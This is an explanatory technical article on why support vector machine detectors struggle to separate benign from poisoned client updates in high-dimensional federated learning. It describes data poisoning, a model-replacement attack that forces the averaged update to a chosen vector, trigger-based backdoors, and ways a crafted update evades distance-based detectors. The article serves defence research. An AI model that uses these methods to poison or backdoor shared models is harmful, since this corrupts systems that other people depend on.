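# Why Margin-Based Classifiers Struggle to Tell Benign from Malicious Model Updates in High-Dimensional Federated Learning

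## What does the server see, and what is a poisoned update?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays where it is, on people's phones or inside hospitals and banks. A central server sends the current model to each participant (a client), which trains it a little on its own examples and sends back only the resulting changes to the model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) lists Google's phone keyboard and Apple's "Hey Siri" voice classifier among the early products that used it.

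In federated learning, clients keep their data, so the server cannot check what data their changes to the model came from. A malicious client can send a harmful change instead of an honest one. One family of defences sorts the incoming changes with a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that fits a boundary between two groups of points or around a single group. But each change may consist of a million numbers or more, and a round of training may bring in only fifty changes. A boundary fitted to so few points in so many dimensions may be no help in classifying the next change.

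### One round of federated averaging

The standard algorithm, which McMahan and colleagues called federated averaging, runs in rounds. The server picks some of the available clients and sends them the current parameters, w. Each client starts from w and runs stochastic gradient descent. It takes a small batch of its examples, computes a small change to the parameters that would reduce the model's error on that batch, makes the change, and moves on to the next batch. In one experiment by McMahan and colleagues, a client held 600 images of handwritten digits and went through them five times in batches of ten, taking 300 steps before it sent anything back.

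Client i ends up with its own parameters wᵢ. Its model update is the difference, uᵢ = wᵢ − w. Some systems have clients upload wᵢ itself, which comes to the same thing, since the server already has w. The server then takes a weighted mean of the updates and adds it to the old parameters:

w(new) = w + p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

Here n is the round size, the number of updates that arrive, and pᵢ is client i's share of all the training examples that the round's clients hold. Suppose three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples, and their updates change one parameter by +0.2, −0.1 and +0.3. The weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so the parameter moves by 0.02 − 0.03 + 0.18 = +0.17. The server does this for every parameter and starts the next round. Avent and colleagues estimate that in typical phone applications a model takes 500 to 10,000 rounds to settle.

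The broadcast matters because it gives every client the same starting parameters. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-reading networks that had started from different random parameters, the result was bad. But when the two networks had started from the same parameters and then trained on different data, their average did better on the full training set than either network alone. A common starting point also makes updates comparable, because the thousandth number in every client's update refers to the same connection in the network.

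### A network as one long vector

A neural network stores its parameters in several arrays, one or two for each layer. To compare updates, the server joins each update's arrays end to end in a fixed order to form a single vector. The dimension, d, is the length of that vector.

The smallest network in the experiments of McMahan and colleagues shows how quickly d grows. It reads images of 28 by 28 pixels, so it has 784 inputs. Each of the 200 units in its first hidden layer has a weight for every input and one extra constant, which gives 200 × 785 = 157,000 parameters. A second layer of 200 units adds 200 × 201 = 40,200, and the ten outputs, one per digit, add 10 × 201 = 2,010. The total is 199,210, for a network that does nothing but recognise single digits. The other networks were larger, and none of them came with a comparable number of clients per round:

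| Network in McMahan and colleagues | Dimension d | Usual round size n | d ÷ n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network, digits | 199,210 | 10 | about 20,000 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 1,663,370 | 10 | about 166,000 |
| Convolutional network, small colour photographs | about 1,000,000 | 10 | about 100,000 |
| Next-character model, Shakespeare | 866,578 | about 115 | about 7,500 |
| Next-word model, social-media posts | 4,950,544 | 200 | about 25,000 |

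These models are tiny by current standards. Large language models have billions of parameters, so if clients train every parameter, d is more than ten million times n even with a hundred clients in the round.

The number of clients per round varies widely, but not nearly enough to close the gap. For training on phones, Avent and colleagues give 50 to 5,000 devices per round, out of a population of at least a million. *On the Outsized Importance of Learning Rates in Local Update Methods* (2020) cites a 2018 run with up to 500 clients in each of 3,000 rounds. When the clients are organisations, there may be only two, and there are seldom more than a hundred. *Scalability and Performance Evaluation of Federated Learning Frameworks* (2026) also gives this range. Academic tests of attacks often use even fewer clients.

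Pooling several rounds gives the server more vectors, but they are not all of the same kind, because the global model changes after every round and the updates that honest training produces change with it. The server also cannot easily build a record of each phone's behaviour, since Avent and colleagues expect a typical phone to take part only once in training a given model. Such a record is easier to build for a group of hospitals, because the same few clients return in every round.

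### What an attacker can send

An attacker who controls one or more clients can interfere at either of two points. The first is data poisoning, in which the attacker alters the training examples but leaves the training procedure alone. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex et al., 2020) studies the simplest version, label flipping, in which malicious clients relabel their pictures of airplanes as birds, train as usual, and upload the result. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the network or tamper with the software.

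In model poisoning, the attacker alters the update itself, which need not look like the result of training. Plain averaging does not protect against this. Suppose one of fifty equally weighted clients is an attacker who wants to change the model by some vector T. The attacker subtracts the sum of the other forty-nine updates from 50T and sends the result. The average then equals T exactly, whatever the honest clients sent. If the attacker can only estimate the other updates, the average differs from T by the sum of the estimation errors divided by fifty.

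*FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) points out that a model poisoner can reproduce any data-poisoning attack by computing the update that the corrupted data would produce and sending it. The reverse does not hold, which is one reason to expect model poisoning to do more harm. How much harm data poisoning does by itself is less settled. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) cites work in which mislabelled data had little effect because averaging diluted it. The results of Tolpegin and colleagues suggest that whether dilution is enough depends mostly on the attacker's share of the clients. They had fifty clients, five of which took part in each round, and in one attack the malicious clients relabelled dogs as cats. With 2% of clients malicious (a single client), the model recognised as many dogs as before. With 10% malicious, the share of dogs it recognised fell by about eight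 percentage points, and with 40% malicious it recognised none.

Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack is meant to make the model worse at everything. In one example from Cao and colleagues, the server trained a digit-reading network using Krum, an aggregation rule that keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. An attack designed against Krum raised the network's error rate from 10% to 90%, which is no better than guessing among the ten digits.

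In a targeted attack, the attacker changes the model's answers on chosen inputs or classes and tries to leave the rest unchanged. Examples include making the model label airplanes as birds or dogs as cats. In the dog experiment, overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4% when the model had stopped recognising dogs altogether, so someone watching overall accuracy could easily miss the attack.

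A backdoor attack trains a model to give a wrong answer when its input contains a trigger. Avent and colleagues describe an attacker who adds a small visual mark to training images of green cars and labels those images "bird". The trained model classifies ordinary green cars correctly but classifies those with the mark as birds. Avent and colleagues treat "targeted" and "backdoor" as synonyms. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, separates them in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. This usage is clearer because an attacker with a trigger decides after training when the fault appears.

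An attacker's aim affects how many clients they need to control. According to NIST, an untargeted attack on a federated model usually requires controlling a large percentage of clients. Avent and colleagues note that a single poisoned round can implant a backdoor, although NIST adds that most backdoors fade once the malicious clients stop taking part.

None of this shows the server what a poisoned update looks like. The crude replacement attack produces a vector far longer than the others in the round, so a simple limit on length catches it. A more careful attacker weakens the attack to make it harder to detect. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that a malicious update can still degrade the model when its coordinate values, its distances to the other updates or its direction are plausible.

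### What the server has to go on

In the usual setting for research on defences, described by Cao and colleagues, the server has the global model and every client's update in every round. It has no access to the clients' data and is not given the number of malicious clients, although several defences require that number, or an upper limit on it, as a setting. The updates are not labelled as benign or malicious. Because the server cannot inspect the data, it also cannot verify how many examples each client holds, so it relies on the clients' reported counts when it weights their updates in the average.

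*Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López and colleagues, 2022) adds clients' identities to the list of what a server holds. This assumption is realistic for a consortium of banks, but Avent and colleagues describe systems for phones that use no client identifiers.

Sometimes the server has a small clean dataset. Cao and colleagues build their defence on one and consider about 100 examples enough. They mention that Google had employees type on its phone keyboard to produce such data. The server can run the same local training as a client on this dataset to get a known honest update. Repeating the training with different batches gives more honest updates, but they all reflect the same small dataset, and none shows what a malicious update looks like. A classifier that needs examples of both kinds has to get the malicious ones elsewhere, in practice from simulated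 attacks.

In some deployed systems, the server sees less than this. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that reveals the sum of the updates but hides the individual ones. Avent and colleagues list one of its limitations as being unable to ensure that clients' inputs are well formed. A detector that examines updates one at a time cannot run on a sum, so SVM detectors need a server that sees each update separately.

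Benign updates also differ from one another. Client data are non-IID (not independent and identically distributed) when clients' datasets come from different distributions, for example when only clients in Australia have many photographs of kangaroos. Benign updates then differ systematically as well as by chance, so an unusual update is weaker evidence of an attack.

### A Gaussian model for the worked examples

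To see what dimension alone does to a detector, it helps to set most of these complications aside. The worked examples all use one artificial setting, the Gaussian model of updates, with d = 1,000,000 and n = 50. The dimension matches the photograph classifier in the table above, and the round size sits at the bottom of the range that Avent and colleagues give for phones. A benign update is

u = m + z

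where m is a vector common to all clients, the direction in which honest training moves the model in that round, and z is noise. Each of the million coordinates of z is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A malicious update is

u = m + mu + z

with fresh noise of the same kind. The vector mu is the shift, the difference between the average malicious update and the average benign one. The server knows neither m nor mu. Fixing the standard deviation at 1 is only a choice of units, so a shift of 0.01 in some coordinate means one hundredth of the ordinary variation between clients there.

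The length of mu, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates, measures how strong the signal is. Very different attacks can produce shifts of the same length. A shift of 10 in a single coordinate has length 10 and is obvious in that coordinate, because noise with standard deviation 1 practically never reaches 10. A shift of 0.01 in each of the 1,000,000 coordinates also has length 10, because the square root of 1,000,000 × 0.0001 is 10, but no single coordinate looks unusual.

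If the server weights all fifty clients equally and five are malicious, the average update shifts by one tenth of mu. Averaging also reduces the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate from 1 to 1/√50, or about 0.14. The noise that hides a malicious update from a detector therefore largely cancels in the average, while the malicious clients' shifts add up because they all point the same way.

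Real updates differ from the Gaussian model in nearly every respect. Their coordinates have different variances and are correlated, so the effective dimension, the number of directions in which updates vary appreciably, can be far smaller than a million. Non-IID data give each client something closer to its own m. Malicious clients that cooperate need not add independent noise, so five of them can send identical vectors or carefully spread ones. Some of these differences make detection easier than the model implies and others make it harder. The model's results therefore describe only the effects of d and n, and can't be used to predict how a detector will perform on a real network.

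## How does a support vector machine separate or enclose updates?

A support vector machine treats each client's update as a point in a space of d dimensions. It can either separate benign updates from malicious ones or enclose only the benign ones. Both tasks lead to nearly the same optimisation problem, and the number of unknowns can depend on the number of updates instead of the number of coordinates.

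### The widest gap between two groups

Vapnik developed the two-class method in 1965 for groups that a flat boundary can separate perfectly. In *Support-Vector Networks* (1995), Cortes and Vapnik extended it to overlapping groups.

Suppose the server has n updates with labels, perhaps from simulated attacks. The label yᵢ is +1 if update uᵢ is malicious and −1 if it is benign. A hyperplane, the counterpart of a straight line in higher dimensions, consists of all points u for which

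v·u + b = 0

Here v is a vector perpendicular to the hyperplane, b is a number that fixes the hyperplane's position, and v·u is an inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. (Textbooks usually write w for v, but w already stands for the model's parameters.) The classifier labels an update malicious if v·u + b is positive and benign if it is negative.

When one hyperplane separates the groups, infinitely many others usually do too. The SVM solution is the one with the largest margin, the distance from the hyperplane to the nearest training point. The distance from any point u to the hyperplane is |v·u + b| ÷ ‖v‖, where ‖v‖ is the length of v. Multiplying v and b by the same number leaves the hyperplane where it was, so we can choose the scale that makes |v·u + b| equal to 1 at the nearest training points. The margin is then 1/‖v‖, and the widest margin belongs to the shortest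 v. This gives the hard-margin problem:

minimise ½‖v‖² subject to yᵢ(v·uᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every i

For example, a model with only two parameters might receive three benign updates, B₁ = (0, 0), B₂ = (4, 0) and B₃ = (2, 1), and two malicious ones, M₁ = (2, 3) and M₂ = (5, 4). B₃ and M₁ are 2 apart and any separating line must pass between them, so no margin can exceed 1. The horizontal line at height 2 achieves this maximum. In the notation above, it has v = (0, 1) and b = −2.

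### Slack for groups that overlap

The hard-margin problem has no solution if the groups overlap, and a single outlier can dominate the result even if they don't. If B₃ moves up to (2, 2.8), just below M₁, the best separating line is at height 2.9, the margin shrinks to 0.1, and ½‖v‖² rises from 0.5 to 50.

The soft-margin SVM lets each point violate its constraint by an amount ξᵢ, its slack, at a price:

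minimise ½‖v‖² + C(ξ₁ + … + ξₙ) subject to yᵢ(v·uᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

A point with slack between 0 and 1 is inside the margin but still on the correct side. A point with slack above 1 is on the wrong side. The user picks the constant C, which sets how heavily slack is penalized relative to a narrow margin. In the altered example, a line at height 1.5 misclassifies B₃, which then needs a slack of about 1.87, but ½‖v‖² drops to 0.22. For any C below about 26, this line gives a lower objective than the line at 2.9, so the optimal solution includes some slack in exchange for a wider margin.

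Cortes and Vapnik minimised the sum of the slacks rather than the number of misclassified points because minimising that number is NP-complete in general, so nobody knows an efficient method for it. Standard software can minimise the sum quickly.

### Why only inner products matter

The hard-margin problem has d + 1 unknowns, the coordinates of v and the number b. An equivalent problem, the dual, has only n. To derive it, attach a multiplier αᵢ ≥ 0 to each constraint and form the Lagrangian

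L = ½‖v‖² − Σ αᵢ[yᵢ(v·uᵢ + b) − 1]

At the solution, the derivatives of L with respect to v and b are zero. The first condition gives v = Σ αᵢyᵢuᵢ, and the second gives Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0. Putting both back into L leaves a problem in the multipliers alone:

maximise Σ αᵢ − ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼyᵢyⱼ(uᵢ·uⱼ) subject to αᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0

The soft margin changes only one thing, an upper limit of C on every αᵢ.

The updates now appear only in the inner products uᵢ·uⱼ. For fifty updates, these form a table of 50 rows and 50 columns with 1,275 distinct entries, however many coordinates each update has. Classifying a new update u also takes only inner products, since v·u = Σ αᵢyᵢ(uᵢ·u). Because v is a weighted sum of the training updates, it lies in the space they span, which has at most fifty dimensions here. The part of a new update perpendicular to that space has no effect on its classification.

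Most multipliers may be zero. The points uᵢ with positive αᵢ are called support vectors. In the hard-margin case, they all lie exactly at the margin. With a soft margin, points that violate the margin are support vectors too. In the first version of the example, the support vectors are B₃ and M₁, each with α = ½, and the formula gives v = ½(2, 3) − ½(2, 1) = (0, 1), as before. The server could delete B₁, B₂ and M₂ and still get the same line.

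### Kernels and curved boundaries

A flat boundary is sometimes too simple. One remedy is to compute a vector of new features φ(u) from each update u, such as products of pairs of coordinates, and look for a hyperplane in the space of those features. However, this space can be very large. Cortes and Vapnik mention that polynomials of degree four or five in 200 variables may require a billion dimensions.

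Since the dual uses only inner products, an SVM doesn't have to compute the features φ(u) themselves. It needs only a kernel, a function k(u, u′) that equals φ(u)·φ(u′) and takes little compute to evaluate. Mercer's condition identifies which functions are inner products in some feature space and can therefore serve as kernels.

The most common choice for detecting anomalies is the Gaussian kernel, also known as the radial basis function or RBF kernel:

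k(u, u′) = exp(−‖u − u′‖² ÷ 2s²)

The Gaussian kernel measures similarity by distance alone. Identical updates have similarity 1. The similarity falls to 0.61 at a distance of s, a width that the user sets, then to 0.14 at 2s and about 0.01 at 3s. The classifier compares a new update with each support vector, weights the similarities by αᵢyᵢ, and adds them up, so each support vector influences the decision mainly within a few widths of itself. The kernel's feature space has infinitely many dimensions, but the server still solves a problem with n unknowns.

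Under this kernel, k(u, u) = 1 for every update u, so every φ(u) has length 1 and lies on the unit sphere in feature space. The inner products between mapped updates are all positive, so any two form an angle of less than 90 degrees and the data occupy one side of the sphere. The one-class SVM uses this geometry.

### The one-class SVM

A server seldom has trustworthy examples of malicious updates. Schölkopf et al. (2001), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, proposed a version of the SVM that needs no labels. It produces a function that is positive in a region holding most of the data and negative elsewhere. The method places a hyperplane in feature space between the data and the origin, as far from the origin as possible:

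minimise ½‖v‖² + (ξ₁ + … + ξₙ) ÷ (nu × n) − rho subject to v·φ(uᵢ) ≥ rho − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

The detector accepts an update as benign if v·φ(u) ≥ rho and rejects it otherwise. The offset rho is the threshold on the score, and the hyperplane lies at a distance of rho/‖v‖ from the origin. With the Gaussian kernel, the hyperplane cuts a cap off the sphere, and the detector accepts the updates in that cap. With the plain inner product as the kernel, the detector accepts everything on the far side of a flat boundary. If rho is positive, an accepted update would still pass after being multiplied by ten, which is a weakness when attackers may send oversized updates.

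The dual has the same form as before, without labels:

minimise ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼk(uᵢ, uⱼ) subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1/(nu × n) and Σ αᵢ = 1

The score of a new update is Σ αᵢk(uᵢ, u), a weighted average of its similarities to the training updates.

The user sets nu, a number between 0 and 1. It is an upper bound on the fraction of training outliers, which are training updates on the rejected side with positive slack, and a lower bound on the fraction of support vectors. Both bounds follow from the two constraints on the multipliers. With n = 50 and nu = 0.1, for example, no αᵢ can exceed 1/5, and the αᵢ must add up to 1. Every training outlier has αᵢ = 1/5, so there can be at most five. Support vectors are the updates with positive αᵢ, and at least five are needed to reach a total of 1.

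Both bounds apply only to the training updates, so a detector that fits its training set may still reject many new benign updates or accept malicious ones. The server must also choose nu before it knows whether anyone is attacking. If all fifty updates in a round are honest and the server fits the detector to them with nu = 0.1, discarding the outliers may remove up to five honest updates.

### Enclosing the updates in a ball

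Support vector data description (SVDD), which Tax and Duin developed, starts from a more direct picture: find the smallest ball that contains the data, apart from a few points that may stick out at a price. With centre c and radius R, the problem is

minimise R² + C(ξ₁ + … + ξₙ) subject to ‖uᵢ − c‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

The same steps as before give c = Σ αᵢuᵢ, with multipliers that add up to 1 and lie between 0 and C. If C is large enough to rule out slack, the smallest ball around the three benign updates in the example has centre (2, 0) and radius 2. B₁ and B₂ lie on its edge, each with α = ½, and B₃ is inside. M₁ and M₂ are at distances 3 and 5 from the centre, so the detector rejects both, even though it was trained without malicious examples.

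A ball can enclose a lot of empty space, though. The point (2, −1.5) is inside this one although it is 2.5 away from every benign update. A kernel gives a boundary that follows the data more closely. With a kernel, the dual of SVDD is

maximise Σ αᵢk(uᵢ, uᵢ) − Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼk(uᵢ, uⱼ) subject to 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C and Σ αᵢ = 1

Under the Gaussian kernel, k(uᵢ, uᵢ) is always 1, so the first sum equals 1 and can be dropped. The remaining expression is the one-class SVM's dual, up to a factor of one half. If C = 1/(nu × n), the two methods have the same multipliers and accept the same updates. Geometrically, a ball and a hyperplane cut the same cap off a sphere. The equivalence also holds for any kernel with constant k(u, u), and for the plain inner product if the server first rescales every update to length 1.

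The table compares the three detectors on the example. The last is the one-class SVM with a Gaussian kernel of width s = 2 and nu = 1/3, fitted to the three benign updates. Its multipliers are about 0.47 each for B₁ and B₂ and 0.07 for B₃, and rho is about 0.566.

| Update | Line: v·u + b (malicious if positive) | Ball: distance from centre (reject above 2) | Gaussian one-class score (reject below 0.566) |
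|---|---|---|---|
| B₁ (0, 0) | −2 | 2 | 0.566 |
| B₂ (4, 0) | −2 | 2 | 0.566 |
| B₃ (2, 1) | −1 | 1 | 0.566 |
| M₁ (2, 3) | +1 | 3 | 0.224 |
| M₂ (5, 4) | +2 | 5 | 0.065 |
| New point (2, −1.5) | −3.5 | 1.5 | 0.458 |

Only the Gaussian detector rejects the new point. All three benign updates lie exactly on its boundary, so it would also reject a fourth benign update slightly further out. A larger s would give a looser boundary. In *Review of Domain-Based Novelty Detection Using One Class Support Vector Machine*, Hussein and Anwar (2025) list this sensitivity to settings among the persistent problems of one-class SVMs and SVDD.

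### Deep SVDD

A fixed kernel measures similarity in the same way whatever the data are. Deep SVDD replaces the fixed feature map with a neural network, φ(u; W), whose weights W it learns together with the ball. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) gives its soft-boundary objective, here without the usual penalty on large weights:

minimise R² + (1 ÷ (nu × n)) Σ max(0, ‖φ(uᵢ; W) − c‖² − R²)

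This is the SVDD objective with the slack written as a maximum, and nu again controls how many training points may fall outside. In training, R is the distance from c within which a fraction 1 − nu of the points lie. A simpler version for mostly clean data drops R and minimises the average squared distance from c. In both versions, a new update's anomaly score is its squared distance from c after the mapping.

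The added freedom allows the network to map every input to c, which makes all the distances zero and minimises the simpler objective perfectly, but leaves the network unable to tell any two updates apart. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) calls preventing this collapse a recurring question in the field. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) still lists the collapse as the first weakness of the basic method, and adds that the usual rules for setting R and c are heuristics that do not guarantee an optimal ball.

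Deep SVDD also has far more unknowns than the other methods, because it must learn the network's weights. A single layer that reduces a million coordinates to 32 features has 32 million weights. With only fifty updates to learn from, the server would have to shrink the input first or train the network on other data.

### Why SVMs had a good name in high dimensions

Hussein and Anwar recommend these boundary methods for high-dimensional data and for small training sets, which sounds like a description of federated learning. The recommendation has a long history, part of it mathematical. The usual bound on a linear classifier's error grows with d. *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (2020) proved the best possible bound of that type for SVMs, which is roughly a constant times d/n. With a million coordinates and fifty updates, d/n is 20,000, so the bound is uninformative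 because an error rate can't exceed 1. Two other kinds of bound do not include d.

One of them counts support vectors. Leave one training point out, fit the SVM to the rest, and check whether it classifies the missing point correctly. If the point was not a support vector, the boundary does not move and the answer is correct, so only support vectors can produce errors. In the two-dimensional example, leaving out M₁ does produce one: the new boundary runs between the benign group and M₂, and M₁ ends up just on the benign side. Leaving out B₃ does no harm. The result is one error in five, and the share of support vectors, two in five, is an upper limit. Averaged over random training sets, this argument gives the bound that Cortes and Vapnik state:

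expected error on a new point ≤ expected number of support vectors ÷ n

They report ratios as low as 0.03 on real problems, and good results in a feature space of a billion dimensions, although the inputs there had only 256 dimensions and the kernel generated the rest. Campi and Garatti (2023), in *Compression, Generalization and Learning*, strengthened the result. Their upper bound uses the support vectors in the actual training set instead of an average over possible training sets. It also covers overlapping groups if one counts the misclassified training points too, and it approaches the plain ratio as the training set grows.

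The other kind of bound uses the margin. Hanneke and Kontorovich (2020), in *Stable Sample Compression Schemes*, proved that if an SVM separates its training data with margin γ, and no training point is further than r from the origin, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error on new points is at most a constant times

r²/(γ²n) + log(1/δ)/n

Doubling every coordinate doubles both r and γ, so only their ratio matters. The perceptron, an older algorithm, shows how a bound can avoid depending on the dimension. It starts with v = 0, goes through the training points repeatedly, and adds yᵢuᵢ to v whenever v misclassifies uᵢ. Suppose some hyperplane through the origin separates the data with margin γ, and let v* be its perpendicular vector of length 1. Each correction raises v*·v by at least γ. It raises ‖v‖² by at most r², because v·yᵢuᵢ ≤ 0 when v misclassifies uᵢ. After k corrections, kγ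 ≤ v*·v ≤ ‖v‖ ≤ r√k, so k is at most r²/γ², regardless of the number of coordinates. Hanneke and Kontorovich showed that the perceptron's final hyperplane satisfies the same error bound as the SVM's.

*Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (Larsen and Schalburg, 2025) proves a generalization bound for the case where some training points fall short of the margin. The bound is the fraction of such points plus terms that shrink as γ²n grows. It holds for every hyperplane, not only the SVM's, and is optimal up to a constant factor.

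These guarantees require training points and new points to be independent draws from the same distribution. Updates fit this assumption poorly, since the global model changes every round and an attacker can design an update after studying the detector. The labels must also be correct, and the hard-margin versions need data that a hyperplane can separate. Even then, a bound is only useful if the support vectors are few or the margin is wide relative to r, which is harder to achieve with small samples. If we ignore the constant and the δ term, a bound of 10% requires a margin of about 3% of r with 10,000 training points, but about 45% of r with fifty. Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu (2022), in *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions*, show that both kinds of bound become trivial once the dimension is so high that every training point is a support vector.

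The SVM's reputation also came from practice, especially with text. In *Text Categorization with Support Vector Machines*, from the late 1990s, Joachims sorted Reuters news stories into 90 topics, using the count of each word as a coordinate. He had 9,603 training stories and 9,962 distinct words. He scored each method at the setting where precision (the share of selected stories that belong to the topic) equals recall (the share of the topic's stories that the method selects). An SVM with a Gaussian kernel scored 86.4, against 72.0 for naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, and 79.9 for Rocchio, then the most popular method in information retrieval. On medical abstracts with 15,561 distinct words, it scored 66.0, against 59.1 for the best of four older methods. The SVMs used every word, while some of the other methods did best on a selection of words or overfitted when given too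 many.

Joachims attributed the success to margins, arguing that SVMs can cope with very many features "if our data is separable with a wide margin". Text also suited SVMs because each document contains only a few of the possible words, nearly all words carry some information about the topic, and most of the topics were linearly separable. The data also had far fewer coordinates per training example than is typical in federated learning, about one for Reuters and 1.6 for the medical data, compared with 20,000 for a million-parameter model and fifty updates.

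## What happens to distances when an update has millions of parameters?

An SVM uses only the inner products of the updates or the distances between them, so it can detect a malicious update only if that update changes those numbers noticeably. With a million coordinates, nearly all the distances in a round are about the same, and even a substantial attack barely changes them.

### Fifty updates, all equally far apart

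Subtracting one benign update from another in the Gaussian model removes the common part m and leaves, in each coordinate, the difference of two independent noise terms. That difference has variance 2, so its square has mean 2 and variance 8. The squared distance between the two updates is the sum of a million such squares, so its mean is 2,000,000 and its standard deviation is √8,000,000, or about 2,828. The distance itself is therefore about 1,414, with a standard deviation of about 1.

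Fifty updates form 1,225 pairs. The closest pair will typically be about 1,411 apart and the furthest about 1,417, a difference of roughly half a percent. With ten coordinates instead of a million, the standard deviation of the distances would still be about 1, but the average distance would be only 4.4, and the furthest pair would be several times as far apart as the closest. The average distance grows as √d while the spread around it stays the same, an effect called distance concentration.

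If one update is malicious, with a shift of length 30, its expected squared distance from a benign update is 2,000,000 + 30² = 2,000,900. The extra 900 is only 0.32 of a standard deviation. If we pick one malicious–benign pair and one benign–benign pair at random, the malicious–benign pair is farther apart only about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Yet the same shift is easy to detect if its direction is known. The inner product of u − m with the unit vector along mu has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for benign updates, but mean 30 for the malicious update. The shift barely changes the distance because the noise is nearly at right angles to mu. By Pythagoras, a step of 30 at right angles to a line of length 1,414 gives a hypotenuse of about 1,414.3.

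### When distances concentrate

The Gaussian model is not a special case. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?* (1999), proved a general result about the distances D from one query point to a set of data points. Let Dmin and Dmax be the smallest and largest of these distances, and let p be any fixed positive number. If

Var(Dᵖ) ÷ (E[Dᵖ])² → 0 as d grows

then for every ε > 0, however small, the probability that Dmax ≤ (1 + ε)Dmin approaches 1. The relative contrast, (Dmax − Dmin)/Dmin, therefore shrinks to zero.

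The theorem assumes that the data points are independent draws from one distribution, that the query point is independent of them, and that the number of data points stays fixed as d grows. Under the condition, Dᵖ divided by its mean tends to 1 for each data point. Since the number of points is fixed, the smallest and largest of these values also tend to 1, and so does their ratio. In the Gaussian model with p = 2, the quantity in the condition is 8d/(2d)² = 2/d, which is two in a million for our updates.

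This can happen even when coordinates are dependent or differ in variance. Beyer and colleagues give an example in which every coordinate correlates with every other and each new one varies more than the last, and the condition still holds. It also holds when the i-th coordinate is normal with variance 1/i, so later coordinates matter less and less. But convergence is then very slow, and a million such coordinates have about the same relative contrast as 126 equally variable ones. Von Brünken and Zimek point out that concentration generally depends on the data's intrinsic dimension (the effective dimension, in the terms used here) and not directly on the number of attributes.

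The condition fails when the points lie on a line, as they do when all coordinates are copies of one another, or on a plane inside the larger space. It can also fail when the data form well-separated clusters and the query falls inside one of them. Durrant and Kabán, in *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful*, proved the converse of the theorem, that the contrast vanishes only if the relative variance does. The condition is therefore an exact test of whether the contrast vanishes.

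The theorem describes a limit, so Beyer and colleagues ran simulations to see how soon the effect appears. They drew a million points uniformly and measured their distances from 1,000 query points. In one dimension, the furthest point was on the order of ten million times as far away as the nearest. That ratio fell by six orders of magnitude in ten dimensions, and was about 4 in twenty. The correlated example behaved almost identically, but points confined to a plane kept their contrast in spaces of up to a hundred dimensions, the most tested. Even the smallest digit-reading network described earlier has 199,210 parameters, so if its updates varied freely in every direction, they would have far more dimensions than it takes for the contrast to disappear.

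### A thin shell around an empty interior

Benign updates are as uniform in their distance from m as in their distance from one another. The squared length of the noise z has a mean of 1,000,000 and a standard deviation of about 1,414 (√2,000,000), so the length of z is about 1,000, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. Nearly every benign update therefore lies in a shell around m with a radius of about 1,000 and a thickness of a few units.

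The updates are also almost at right angles to one another as seen from m. The cosine of the angle between two noise vectors has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, or 0.001, so the angle is nearly always within about a fifth of a degree of 90. This is why the distance between two updates is about 1,414, the hypotenuse of a right-angled triangle whose other two sides are 1,000. At most three points can all be the same distance apart on a plane, and at most four in ordinary space, but in a million dimensions fifty random points are almost exactly the same distance apart.

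Benign updates almost never fall inside the shell. For one to come within 990 of m, its squared distance would have to be 14 standard deviations below average, which has a probability of less than one in 10⁴⁰. Although the Gaussian density is highest at m, there is hardly any volume nearby. A ball of radius 990 has 0.99^1,000,000 times the volume of a ball of radius 1,000, or less than one part in 10^4,000.

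The average of the fifty updates does lie in the empty interior, about 141 from m and 990 from each update. It is therefore closer to every client's update than any two clients' updates are to each other. An attacker can place a malicious update there too, and a detector that looks for distant points will not reject it.

Benign updates are also sparse in high dimensions. Suppose the server mapped where they occur by recording whether each coordinate is above or below m. Six coordinates give 64 combinations, already more than the fifty updates in the round. Twenty give about a million. With a million coordinates, the number of combinations has 301,030 digits, and the fifty updates can occupy at most fifty of them. The probability that two benign updates fall within half the usual distance of each other has about 138,000 zeros after the decimal point, so no realistic number of clients would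 give an update the near neighbours that some methods need to estimate the local density of benign updates.

### How large a shift does a distance test need?

Suppose the server somehow knows m exactly and flags any update that is too far from it. This is a simple form of the ball that SVDD fits, with the centre supplied for free. The squared distance of a benign update has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). A shift mu raises the mean by ‖mu‖². To put the average malicious update k standard deviations above the average benign one, the attack must satisfy

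‖mu‖² = k√(2d), or ‖mu‖ = √k × (2d)^¼

The required shift therefore grows as the fourth root of the dimension. With d = 1,000,000 and k = 3, the shift is √4,243, or about 65. A threshold at that point would flag about one benign update in 740 and miss half of the malicious updates with a shift of 65. A server that knew the direction of mu could get the same error rates at a shift of 3, in any number of dimensions.

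| Dimension d | Typical distance of a benign update from m | Shift needed for three standard deviations | The same shift spread evenly, per coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 6.5 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 21 | 0.21 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 65 | 0.065 |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 206 | 0.021 |

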